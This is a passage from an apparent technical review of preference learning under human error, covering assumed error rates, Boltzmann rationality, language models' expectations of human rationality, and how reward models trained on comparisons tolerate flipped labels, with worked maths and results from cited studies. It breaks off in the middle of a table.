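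In the flight task, the three flights in each round don't depend on earlier choices, so a mistake can't lead to worse questions later. If a deterministic learner also chose its own questions, errors may therefore do more harm than Qiu and colleagues measured.

Toubia, Hauser and Simester simulated people who answered with varying accuracy to find out when adapting the questions was worthwhile. They also varied how much preferences differed from person to person, how they chose the questions, and how they estimated the partworths, testing 32 combinations in total. *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* notes that the polyhedral method performs worse when people make many errors.

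Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, responded by adding an error model. They point out that the original method is deterministic and lets response errors carry over into later questions. Their version treats the region of possible partworths probabilistically and accounts for response error when choosing the next question. It can also use prior knowledge that some preferences are more common than others. Both versions are symbolic but handle mistakes differently, and the flight experiment lacks this kind of comparison.

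In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues used *regularisation*, a machine-learning method that balances fitting the answers against keeping the estimated preferences simple, so that one odd answer has less influence. Their questionnaires performed better than existing ones in most cases, both in simulations and in an online study of 500 people.

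## What if the learner assumes the wrong amount of error?

Every learner that accounts for human error needs an estimate of how often people make mistakes, and its designer usually has to guess. Under the constant-error model, a wrong guess does little harm if the learner only has to pick the best-fitting reward function. A wrong guess matters more if the learner's actions depend on how confident it is, or if it uses the Boltzmann model.

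### The constant-error ranking stays the same

Under the constant-error model, if all candidates start with equal probabilities, those with fewer mismatches rank higher. The assumed error rate doesn't affect this order, as long as it is below (k − 1)/k and every choice has the same number of options, k. Learners that assume error rates of 5% and 40% therefore produce the same ranking, but with different levels of confidence.

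The traveller who values an hour at $50 shows the difference. Because she mistakenly refused to pay $40 to save an hour, the learner rated $30 as the most likely value after three answers. After two more answers, both correct, it rated $50 as the most likely.

| Assumed error rate | Probability of $30 (wrong) after three answers | Probability of $50 (right) after five answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 86% |
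| 20% | 62% | 55% |
| 40% | 31% | 29% |

A low assumed rate makes the learner confident in whichever value is ahead, right or wrong.

### When confidence changes the decision

A learner that acts on its posterior average can make different decisions at different assumed error rates. After three answers, the average is $30 if the learner assumes a 5% error rate, $34 at 20% and $44 at 40%. Only at 40% does the learner accept a $40 offer on her behalf, which is what she would want. A high assumed rate keeps the average near its starting point, which in this example is the true value.

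Unequal priors have a similar effect. Suppose earlier customers suggest that $30 is nine times as common as $50, but after five answers $30 has one more mismatch than $50. At an assumed error rate of 10%, the extra mismatch divides the odds of $30 by nine, making the two values equally likely. The learner therefore favours $50 if it assumes a lower rate and $30 if it assumes a higher one.

The assumed error rate also affects which question a learner asks next and when it stops asking. To be 95% certain about a two-option question, a learner needs one option to be ahead by two answers if it assumes a 10% error rate, and by four if it assumes 30%. If it assumes 10% but the person errs 30% of the time, it stops at a lead of two and is wrong 16% of the time, although it estimates the risk at about 1%. If it assumes 30% but the person errs only 10% of the time, it is almost never wrong, but it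 asks five questions on average instead of the 2.4 it would need with the correct rate.

### The Boltzmann ranking can change

Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a mistake depends on its size, and changing β can change how the candidates rank. The table shows the results for three values of β, using the same five answers from the traveller.

| Assumed β, per dollar | Best-fitting value | Its probability |
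|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $90 | 22% |
| 0.1 | $50 | 67% |
| 1 | $50 | over 99.9% |

At β = 0.01, the learner treats her answers as almost random and nearly ignores the prices. Each yes raises its estimate by about as much as each no lowers it. She said yes three times and no twice, so the highest value is narrowly the most probable, and $50 still has a probability of 21%.

A high β looks best here because her one mistake was small. After her careless refusal of $20 in the earlier example, the same β made the learner favour $30 over the true value with near certainty. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of $30 would have been less than 3 to 1.

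### Why overestimating β is usually worse

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions about the assumed coefficient, written β̂ to distinguish it from the person's real one. Their second proposition is that a learner becomes more confident as β̂ rises. After a choice c, the posterior is

$$P(\theta\mid c,\hat\beta)\;\propto\;\frac{P(\theta)}{1+\sum_{o\neq c}\exp\!\big(\hat\beta\,[\,r(o;\theta)-r(c;\theta)\,]\big)}$$

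When β̂ is zero, the choice has no effect and the posterior equals the prior. As β̂ grows without limit, each exponential shrinks to zero if the rejected option is worse than c under θ, and grows to infinity if it is better. A reward function therefore keeps its prior weight if c is its single best option and drops to zero if another option is better. This is the deterministic learner's rule, so assuming perfect choices amounts to the largest possible overestimate of β. (The proof compares these two extremes and doesn't establish that confidence rises at every step between them.)

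A learner with a huge but finite β̂ differs from the deterministic learner only when answers contradict each other. Contradictory answers leave the deterministic learner with no candidates, but this learner picks the value that minimizes the total cost of the mistakes. For the traveller's five answers, that total is $10 if v is $50 and $20 if v is $30, so it picks $50.

The third proposition gives an upper bound of e<sup>−β̂Δ</sup> on the true reward function's likelihood after a mistake. Doubling β̂ squares this bound, so a bound of 1% becomes 0.01%.

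The first proposition, that the true reward function remains a best fit at any β̂ if the person always chooses optimally, is too strong as stated. The proof relies on the true reward function ranking the chosen option first, but the Boltzmann likelihood also depends on the size of the reward gap between the options. If the traveller accepts a single $40 offer, a learner with β̂ = 0.1 gives her answer a likelihood of 73% under the true value of $50 and 99% under $90, so $90 fits better.

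An optimal choice among k options always has a likelihood of at least 1/k under the true reward function, whatever β̂ is. One correct choice can therefore lower the true reward function's likelihood relative to any rival by at most a factor of k, while one mistake can lower it by a factor that grows without limit as β̂ rises. This supports the researchers' advice to choose a low β̂ when a good estimate of β isn't available.

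### Tests in gridworlds and with people

Ghosal and colleagues tested the advice in simulated grids of 10 × 10 coloured tiles. A reward function gave each of four colours a value, and the learner kept exact probabilities for 1,000 candidate reward functions. The simulated person gave one of three kinds of feedback: a demonstration of a route, a comparison of two routes, or an emergency stop that halted a robot partway.

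Three learners each inferred an unknown reward function from five pieces of feedback. The first assumed β = 1, a common default, and the second knew the true β. The third estimated β in a calibration phase, in which the person pursued four known reward functions and answered five queries about each. Its estimates of β were off by about 0.05 on average.

When the simulated person chose very noisily, the calibrated learner had much lower regret than the default learner and did about as well as the one that knew β. When the person was more reliable than the default learner assumed, all three learners had similar regret.

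The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. One group was short-sighted and tended to focus on the most intense moments. For this group, on a scale where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is no better than acting at random, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a calibrated β and 0.05 with an exact model of both biases. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the last two figures are hard to tell apart. Calibration didn't help with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about uncertain outcomes. It also failed when every candidate reward function fitted the biased behaviour about equally well.

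A study with seven people gave some support to these results. The participants gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions that the researchers showed them. The researchers made demonstrations hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding if the participant didn't steer. They estimated β from four of the reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth. Calibrating β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were close to optimal. The benefit was clearest when the learner chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). However, the sample was small, and the participants were pursuing assigned goals instead of their own preferences.

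### What a low β costs

In the gridworlds, underestimating β made the default learner's estimates of the colour values less accurate, even though its regret barely changed. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to reward functions that differ by a constant but lead to the same behaviour. The error would matter to someone who wants to know how strong a person's preferences are.

Assuming too low a β can also lead the learner to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one test, simulated people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for everything undervalued the comparisons, and correcting the β it used to choose queries mattered most. In another test, the learner assumed β = 10 when the true values were between 0.1 and 1, and correcting the β it used to interpret the answers mattered more.

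### Why choices alone can't reveal β

Doubling every reward while halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because the Boltzmann formula uses only the product of the two. A traveller who cares mildly about flights but chooses carefully can therefore behave exactly like one with strong preferences who chooses carelessly, and the learner can't distinguish them even with more data.

This ambiguity can protect a learner that is free to scale its rewards. If it assumes half the true β, it infers weights at twice their true size. The ratios between the weights are still right, so it recommends the same options as it would with the true β.

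Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide a framework for proving whether a learner with a wrong model of behaviour, given unlimited data, still finds a reward function that ranks all possible courses of action correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that, by this standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β. If the learner instead assumes that people choose perfectly, it can tolerate essentially no departure from perfect choice, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

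The gridworld results are consistent with this. Those learners had five pieces of feedback instead of unlimited data, and their candidate reward functions all had the same size (a vector length of 1), so a learner with a wrong β couldn't compensate by rescaling the rewards.

The traveller's rewards also have a fixed scale, because they are in dollars. Suppose she accepts a $40 offer 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 0.1 per dollar correctly infers that an hour is worth $50 to her. One that assumes 0.05 infers $60, and one that assumes 0.2 infers $45. If she also accepts a $60 offer 27% of the time, only v = $50 and β = 0.1 fit both acceptance rates.

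Researchers can therefore make β measurable by fixing the scale, for example by expressing rewards in dollars or requiring the weights to add up to 1. The second method is only a convention, and it makes someone who cares more about every feature look more rational. That does no harm when the learner is choosing flights for one person, but it means researchers can't use the weights to compare how much two people care.

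Calibration avoids the problem by assigning people a goal, so that the reward function is known and only β has to be estimated. This assumes that people are as careful with an assigned goal as with their own, and Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that assigning someone a goal may be difficult.

### Inferring preferences and errors together

A Bayesian learner doesn't have to settle on one error rate. It can keep probabilities for every combination of reward function and error parameters, written ψ here, and update them together:

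$$P(\theta,\psi\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(\psi)\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i\mid\theta,\psi,O_i)$$

Adding up the probabilities over all values of ψ then gives the posterior for the preferences alone. This step is called *marginalisation*.

Suppose the learner considers error rates of 5%, 20% and 40% equally likely before the traveller answers. Her first five answers provide little evidence about which is right, changing the probabilities to 13%, 40% and 48%. The learner then gives the true value of $50 a probability of 47%, which is between the figures it would reach by assuming an error rate of 20% or 40%. But if she answers the $40 and $60 questions 20 times each, with four mistakes on each, the probability of a 20% error rate rises to 97%. Repeated questions help because inconsistent answers to the same question must include mistakes, whatever her preferences are.

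*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applied joint inference to three language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played three games in which their own earnings could conflict with a partner's or with the environment. The researchers gave the models 24 sets of priorities, then inferred those priorities from their choices.

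The error model combined a Boltzmann coefficient with a small chance of a random choice. It also allowed for short-sighted planning, discounting of later rewards and a habit of repeating the previous action. To fix the scale, the researchers required the sizes of the main preference weights to add up to 1. They ran 100 of each game's 500 scenarios ten times each, so that variation in choices within the same situation would help them estimate the error parameters.

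The joint model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a model that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect decisions. Its estimates also broadly matched the assigned priorities, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, but they weren't always close. For models told to care only about the environment, the average estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

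That gap could mean that the models didn't follow their instructions in the second game, or that the error model described their decisions there poorly. Abels and colleagues caution that estimating preferences and errors jointly doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate them. A small contribution to a shared fund, for instance, may come from indifference to the partner or from a failure to plan ahead. When the data fit both explanations, the conclusion depends on the prior, and their prior favoured nearly optimal decisions.

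### How rational do language models expect people to be?

A language model that infers someone's preferences has no explicit β, but researchers can look for signs of how much error it assumes. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose in 9,831 problems. They compared the predictions with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule, whereas people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to the human choices when the researchers asked it about monkeys instead of people.

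Someone who prefers a certain $5 to an even chance of $11 breaks the rule but may be following her own preferences exactly, so the 0.48 doesn't measure mistakes in the sense that matters for preference inference. GPT-4o's predictions may underestimate people's dislike of risk as well as their errors.

A second test was closer to preference inference. The models compared pairs of choices between bags of sweets to judge which was stronger evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices had a correlation of 0.97 with human rankings and 0.95 with those of a Bayesian model. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models assume people are rational, as people do when interpreting others' behaviour. But the Bayesian model used the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, so it allowed for mistakes. A ranking also shows only which evidence is stronger, not how much a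 single choice should change the learner's beliefs.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected the same of others, they would all choose 0. Students in the original experiment averaged 36.73. Five language models averaged between 2.80 and 22.24 against similar opponents. The best guess against those students would have been about 24, so the two GPT-4o models were nearly right, while Llama 4 Maverick greatly overestimated how well its opponents would reason.

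HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the same pattern for opponents ranging from first-year students to experienced scientists, but the results for experts are more mixed. Against an audience from game theory conferences, whose average guess was 18.98, the best guess would have been about 12, and three of the five models guessed higher. The prompt also told the models that they had the same skills as their opponents, so their guesses may partly reflect role-playing.

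Training may explain some of these expectations. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model trained only to predict text and a version further trained to give responses people approve of. In games with several rounds, where people bargain, retaliate and build reputations, the base model predicted human decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The further-trained models did better on one-shot games, by about four to one, and on choices between lotteries, by about two to one. In the one-shot games, their predictions were also closer to what game theory prescribes. Expecting textbook behaviour therefore improves predictions when people come close to it but worsens them otherwise.

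None of these experiments measures the error rate that a language model assumes when it learns one person's preferences from a series of choices. The traveller's first three answers could be used to measure it. If a model started with equal probabilities for the five values and gave $30 a probability of 90% after those answers, it would be acting as if she erred 5% of the time. A probability of 62% would correspond to an error rate of 20%.

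## How many wrong labels can reward models trained on comparisons absorb?

Developers train reward models on pairs of outputs, each labeled with the one a person preferred. The usual training method is equivalent to the two-option Boltzmann model, so it allows for some wrong labels. In tests on language datasets, reward models still ranked most pairs correctly when about 30% of the labels were wrong. In simulated robotics, where labels are scarcer, the same error rate ruined performance on many tasks. Accuracy on test comparisons can also miss the damage, because it doesn't measure how a program behaves after it is trained to earn high scores from the reward model.

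### What a flipped label does to the scores

A reward model gives each output a score, r. Call the output that the label marks as better w and the other one l. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out the standard way to fit the scores, which is to minimise the average logistic loss over all labelled pairs:

$$L(w,l)=-\ln\sigma\big(r(w)-r(l)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

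Here σ(r(w) − r(l)) is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the label. The formula needs no rationality coefficient because training can scale the scores up or down instead.

Each label pushes the chosen output's score up relative to the other's, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite label. If the better output is 3 points ahead, a correct label pushes with a strength of only 0.05. A flipped label pushes the other way with a strength of 0.95, so it cancels about 20 correct ones.

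The scores settle where the pushes balance. If all the labels were correct to begin with and someone flips a random share ε of them, the balance comes at a gap of

$$r(w)-r(l)=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This is 2.2 when ε is 10%, 0.8 at 30% and zero at 50%. Below 50%, the better output stays ahead.

People don't always agree about a pair, even before any flips. If a share p of labels would favour the first output, flipping each label with probability ε changes that share to ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The table shows the effect on the gap the model learns.

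| Score gap without flips | Gap with 10% flipped | Gap with 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.83 |

When a fraction ε of labels is flipped, small gaps between scores shrink to about 1 − 2ε of their true size, and large gaps shrink by a greater proportion. This can change a ranking even with unlimited data, whereas shrinking every gap by the same proportion would not. Suppose outputs A, B, C and D have true scores of 4, 3, 1.5 and 0, and 20% of labels are flipped. If people compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D, the model places A 1.3 points above D. It places B 0.8 above C and C 0.8 above D, which puts B 1.6 above D and therefore ahead of A.

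Enough direct comparisons of A and B would correct the order. Adding a chance of a random answer to the likelihood, as Christiano and colleagues did, would also correct it if the assumed rate was right.

### Early tests with simulated robots

B-Pref's simulated teachers, introduced in 2021, gave researchers a standard way to test the effect of wrong labels. Lee and colleagues used them to test PEBBLE and an older method. PEBBLE lets a simulated robot explore without feedback, then repeatedly collects comparisons, updates a reward model and trains the robot on the new scores. Both methods worked fairly well when all the labels were correct but often did poorly when some were wrong. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that PEBBLE's performance in those tests fell by 20% when 10% of labels were wrong.

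Later results suggest that the harm from wrong labels varies widely between tasks. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran PEBBLE on a walking task, scored by total reward, and a button-pressing task, scored by success rate. Compared with perfect labels, flipping 10% of labels lowered PEBBLE's score by 15% on walking and 7% on button-pressing. Flipping 30% lowered it by 51% and 78%, even though the researchers had doubled the number of labels.

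These robots had few labels to learn from. The walking task used 500 comparisons at the lower error rate and 1,000 at the higher one. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn general patterns first and memorise wrong labels later. Memorising is a greater danger when a network trains repeatedly on a small dataset. Errors can also affect later data, because a bad reward model trains the robot to behave badly and the next comparisons then show that behaviour.

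### Swapped labels in a language dataset

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a much larger dataset, HH-RLHF, in which people compared responses from AI assistants. Wu swapped the labels of a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained two language models as reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

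Swapping about 16% of labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma halved the average margin, which is the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. DeBERTa's accuracy fell more slowly than its margin, dropping by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance, a drop of 17.4 points, only when 50% were swapped.

A halved margin partly reflects an appropriate loss of confidence, so Wu's description of it as half the reward signal makes the result sound worse than it is. The logistic loss should halve small gaps between scores when 25% of labels are flipped, and large gaps at a lower flip rate. A smaller margin can still affect later training if the developer also penalises a program for departing from its original behaviour, because the penalty then counts for more relative to the scores. Rescaling the scores would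 fix this.

Measured accuracy, however, understates the damage, because some of the test labels are wrong too. Wu estimates that 10–15% of HH-RLHF's original labels are wrong. If 15% of the test labels are wrong at random, a measured fall of 4.5 points corresponds to a real fall of 6.4. The training labels also contained errors before any were swapped, so the total error rate was higher than the swap rate. If Wu's estimate is right, the margin halved at a total error rate of 23–26% for DeBERTa and 36–38% for Gemma.

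Individual judgements can also change with little effect on overall accuracy. DeBERTa trained with only 10% of labels swapped disagreed with DeBERTa trained on the original labels on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy barely moved, so most of these changes must have cancelled out. Some might have occurred without any swaps, because training is partly random.

With 50% of the labels swapped, the labels carried no information. The model's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length, so the model had come to favour long answers.

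Wu also measured the effect on *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. For each of 200 prompts, the reward models chose from up to 64 responses, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored their choices. That model's own choices improved the score by 0.335, but this figure is inflated because the same model did the choosing and the scoring. The improvement shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and vanished at 50%. Each model's own top score kept rising as N grew, even when its choices were no better than random, because adding responses can never lower the highest score.

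These swaps were random. When Wu instead swapped the labels in the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the reward models lost nearly all of their signal.

### Random labels on a seven-point scale

Some datasets record how strongly a person prefers one response over another. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, which uses seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their *ordinal* model learns cut-off points for the gap between two responses' scores. A gap above the highest cut-off makes "significantly better" the most probable label.

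They replaced between 25% and 100% of the labels with random levels and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version. A random level favours the wrong response only three times in seven and is a tie one time in seven, so fewer preferences are reversed than labels replaced. The second column below gives the share of preferences reversed. The other columns give accuracy on two standard tests of reward models, where guessing would score about 50%.

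| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

With 25% of labels replaced, the model matches its clean performance on RM-Bench, but its accuracy on RewardBench is four points lower. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as matching clean performance, and the four-point drop may be chance. In a separate test, they moved labels up or down by a single level, which never reverses a preference. RewardBench accuracy was 80.8% with 75% of the labels moved and 84.6% with all of them moved, so results can vary by about four points for reasons other than the amount of noise.

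With nearly a third of preferences reversed, the Llama reward model lost 12 points on RewardBench, which is mild compared with PEBBLE's losses. One likely reason is that Llama has already learned a lot about language before it sees any labels, whereas the robots' reward models start with no such knowledge.

### Does more data still help when a third of labels are wrong?

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much a language model's responses improve as the reward model gets more comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human and supplied the true scores. Smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The researchers then used the smaller models for best-of-N selection, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the largest improvement in the true score.

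Their theory gives an upper limit on that improvement:

$$\text{improvement}\le\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ<sub>R</sub> is the spread of true scores, M is the number of comparisons, K limits how far selection can depart from the language model's usual responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When M is the limiting factor, the improvement grows with √(ln M). If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

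The limit is the same whether the labels are perfect or follow the Boltzmann model. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some method achieves growth of the same form with Boltzmann labels, though the constant depends on the amount of noise.

The noisy experiments used labels drawn from the Boltzmann model, 33.6% of which were wrong. The predicted curve still explained 95–96% of the variation in the results, compared with about 99% for the same models with perfect labels, but a plain logarithm fitted the noisy results about equally well. These fits show how well the curve's shape matches the results, but not how much the wrong labels reduced the improvement.

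This is also an easier test than flipping 33.6% of labels at random, because Boltzmann errors fall mainly on close pairs and the logistic loss already assumes errors of this kind.

### Why accurate reward models can produce bad behaviour

People usually build a reward model to train a *policy*, the rule by which a robot or language model chooses what to do. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward model can do well on test comparisons and still produce a bad policy. For three simulated robot tasks, they trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons with no wrong labels.

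| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on its scores | Success of policy trained on true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most training examples showed the spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher scores for moving the spoon further in that direction, when it should have learned to give them for bringing the spoon closer to the mouth. The two rules give the same answer until the spoon reaches the mouth. The robot trained on these scores moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The test comparisons came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training data, so they rarely exposed the mistake.

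Training also pushes a policy toward whatever scores highest, so a reward model's rare mistakes matter more than they do in a test. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score, and the reward model ranks all the others perfectly. Only about 0.2% of random test pairs include such a response, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. But if it chooses the best of 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that it will pick a bad one.

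Wrong labels make these failures worse. Tien and colleagues repeated their tests with four types of imperfect teacher, including one with 10% of its labels flipped. They report that test accuracy stayed high while the policies performed much worse, but they show the 10% result only in a plot. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

Even a few errors seemed to matter. Another of their teachers followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and mislabelled less than 3% of comparisons in one set of tests. Adding more of its comparisons still appeared to make the policy worse. In the feeding task, they also measured the distance between the learned and true reward functions, where zero means the two are equivalent. On behaviour like that in the training data, the reward function learned from noisy labels was closer to the true one than the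 function learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away on the behaviour that the robot went on to learn (0.164 against 0.130).

High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has tolerated the wrong labels in its training data. A better check is to train a policy on the reward model and score that policy with the true reward function. Researchers can do this in simulation because they wrote that function.

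### Filtering out suspect labels

RIME, a method from Cheng and colleagues, treats a label as a likely mistake if the reward model gives it a very low probability.

The cut-off depends on how well the model fits the labels it trusts. Suppose its loss on a correct label is never more than ρ. It then gives correct labels a probability of at least e<sup>−ρ</sup>, so a wrong label gets at most 1 − e<sup>−ρ</sup> and has a loss of at least

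$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right)\approx-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

With ρ = 0.1, any wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it trusted in the previous update. It also adds an allowance for instability, because the robot's behaviour keeps changing and correct labels for new behaviour can have a high loss. This allowance shrinks over time. RIME trains on labels with a loss below the cut-off. It flips labels that the model gives a probability below 1 in 1,000, trains on the flipped versions, and leaves out the rest.

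The reward model can reinforce its own mistakes. If it starts out wrong, it will discard or flip the labels that could correct it, much as the deterministic learner discards any choice that doesn't fit its model. To lower this risk, Cheng and colleagues first train the reward model to predict the exploration bonus that the robot received before any feedback, which gives the model a better starting point than random scores.

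The tests of RIME used error rates of up to 30%, and the table gives results at 30%. Success rates are percentages, and the other two scores are total rewards.

| Task | PEBBLE | PEBBLE, dropping high-loss labels | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 431 | 572 | 741 |
| Walking on four legs | 125 | 295 | 301 |
| Pressing a button | 22% | 74% | 80% |
| Hammering | 9% | 38% | 59% |

The middle column shows a simpler filter that drops up to 30% of labels, starting with the ones with the highest loss. It achieved most of RIME's improvement on two tasks, though its 30% limit happened to match the true error rate. *Label smoothing*, which trains the model to be 95% confident in every label instead of 100%, gave little or no benefit. It makes the model less confident in correct and incorrect labels alike. Lee and colleagues had also found it ineffective.

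Filtering out wrong labels doesn't remove the need for more data. With the same number of labels, raising the error rate from 10% to 30% cut RIME's success rate at pressing a button from nearly 100% to 39%, and at hammering from 47% to 2%. Doubling the number of labels raised the button-pressing rate to 80%.

Five students without robotics training used 100 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts, but the robot trained with RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row. Some of these disagreements may have been differences of opinion about what makes a good backflip.

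### Voting on batches of labels

The batch-cutting method of Xie and colleagues extends the deterministic learner's process of elimination to neural networks. It collects labels in batches, usually of ten, and lets reward functions disagree with a few labels in each batch so that a single wrong label doesn't eliminate the true reward function.

Xie and colleagues choose a *conservativeness level*, γ, the largest share of wrong labels they expect in any batch. Each label counts as one vote for every reward function that agrees with it. They keep a reward function if it gets at least (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down, in a batch of N labels. With N = 10 and γ = 20%, it needs eight votes. They prove that this rule always keeps the true reward function if no batch has more wrong labels than γ allows.

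Random errors often break that condition. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten has more than two wrong labels 32% of the time, so the true reward function has only a 2% chance of surviving ten batches. In the experiments, the researchers flipped randomly chosen labels within each batch and set γ to the actual error rate. If each batch contained exactly that share of wrong labels, the condition always held, but it would not always hold with labels from real people.

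The method also can't list every possible neural network, so it keeps 16 and adjusts them to win enough votes, using a smoothed version of the vote count. The proof guarantees that the true reward function stays in the allowed set, but not that any of the 16 networks is close to it.

The results were good nevertheless. The comparison method below trains its reward model in the same way as PEBBLE.

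| Task | Loss at 30% error, PEBBLE-style training | Loss at 30% error, batch cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 70% | 19% |
| Walking | 38% | 9% |
| Standing up | 35% | 21% |

Each loss is relative to the same method's score with perfect labels. In one test where 20% of labels were wrong, setting γ too high, at 30%, worked about as well as setting it to 20%, but setting it to 0 did much worse.

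### Comparing behaviour with preferred examples

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), by Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, presents a different method, SARA, which learns one internal representation of the examples that people preferred and scores new behaviour by its similarity to that representation.

A simplified version shows why pooling examples can help. Describe each example by a list of features, and let μ<sub>w</sub> and μ<sub>l</sub> be the average features of the truly better and truly worse examples. If a random share ε of labels is flipped, the difference between the average "preferred" and average "rejected" example becomes

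$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mu_w+\varepsilon\mu_l\big]-\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mu_l+\varepsilon\mu_w\big]=(1-2\varepsilon)(\mu_w-\mu_l)$$

The difference shrinks but keeps the same direction, so it ranks new examples in the same order. A single wrong label also has little influence on an average over many examples. However, the average used in this simplified version may not match anyone's preference. If people like both very fast and very slow walking, for example, the average favours a medium pace.

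### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the developer knows the flip rate, a change to the loss can cancel the average effect of the flips. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) do this in *Provably Robust DPO*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but uses the same kind of logistic loss.

The aim is to find a corrected loss, L̃, whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. If w is truly better, the label says so with probability 1 − ε and says the opposite with probability ε. The same must hold with w and l exchanged, which gives two equations:

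$$(1-\varepsilon)\tilde L(w,l)+\varepsilon\tilde L(l,w)=L(w,l)$$

$$(1-\varepsilon)\tilde L(l,w)+\varepsilon\tilde L(w,l)=L(l,w)$$

Multiply the top equation by 1 − ε and the bottom one by ε, then subtract. The terms in L̃(l, w) cancel, and L̃(w, l) is left with a factor of (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε. Therefore

$$\tilde L(w,l)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(w,l)-\varepsilon L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

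The correction is right on average, but individual values become extreme as ε approaches 50%. For the logistic loss, L(l, w) − L(w, l) is simply the score gap, Δ = r(w) − r(l). The corrected losses for the two possible labels therefore differ by Δ/(1 − 2ε), and the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde L)=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

The table shows the result for a pair with a score gap of 1, where the ordinary loss on the correct label is 0.31.

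| Flip rate | Corrected loss, correct label | Corrected loss, flipped label | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
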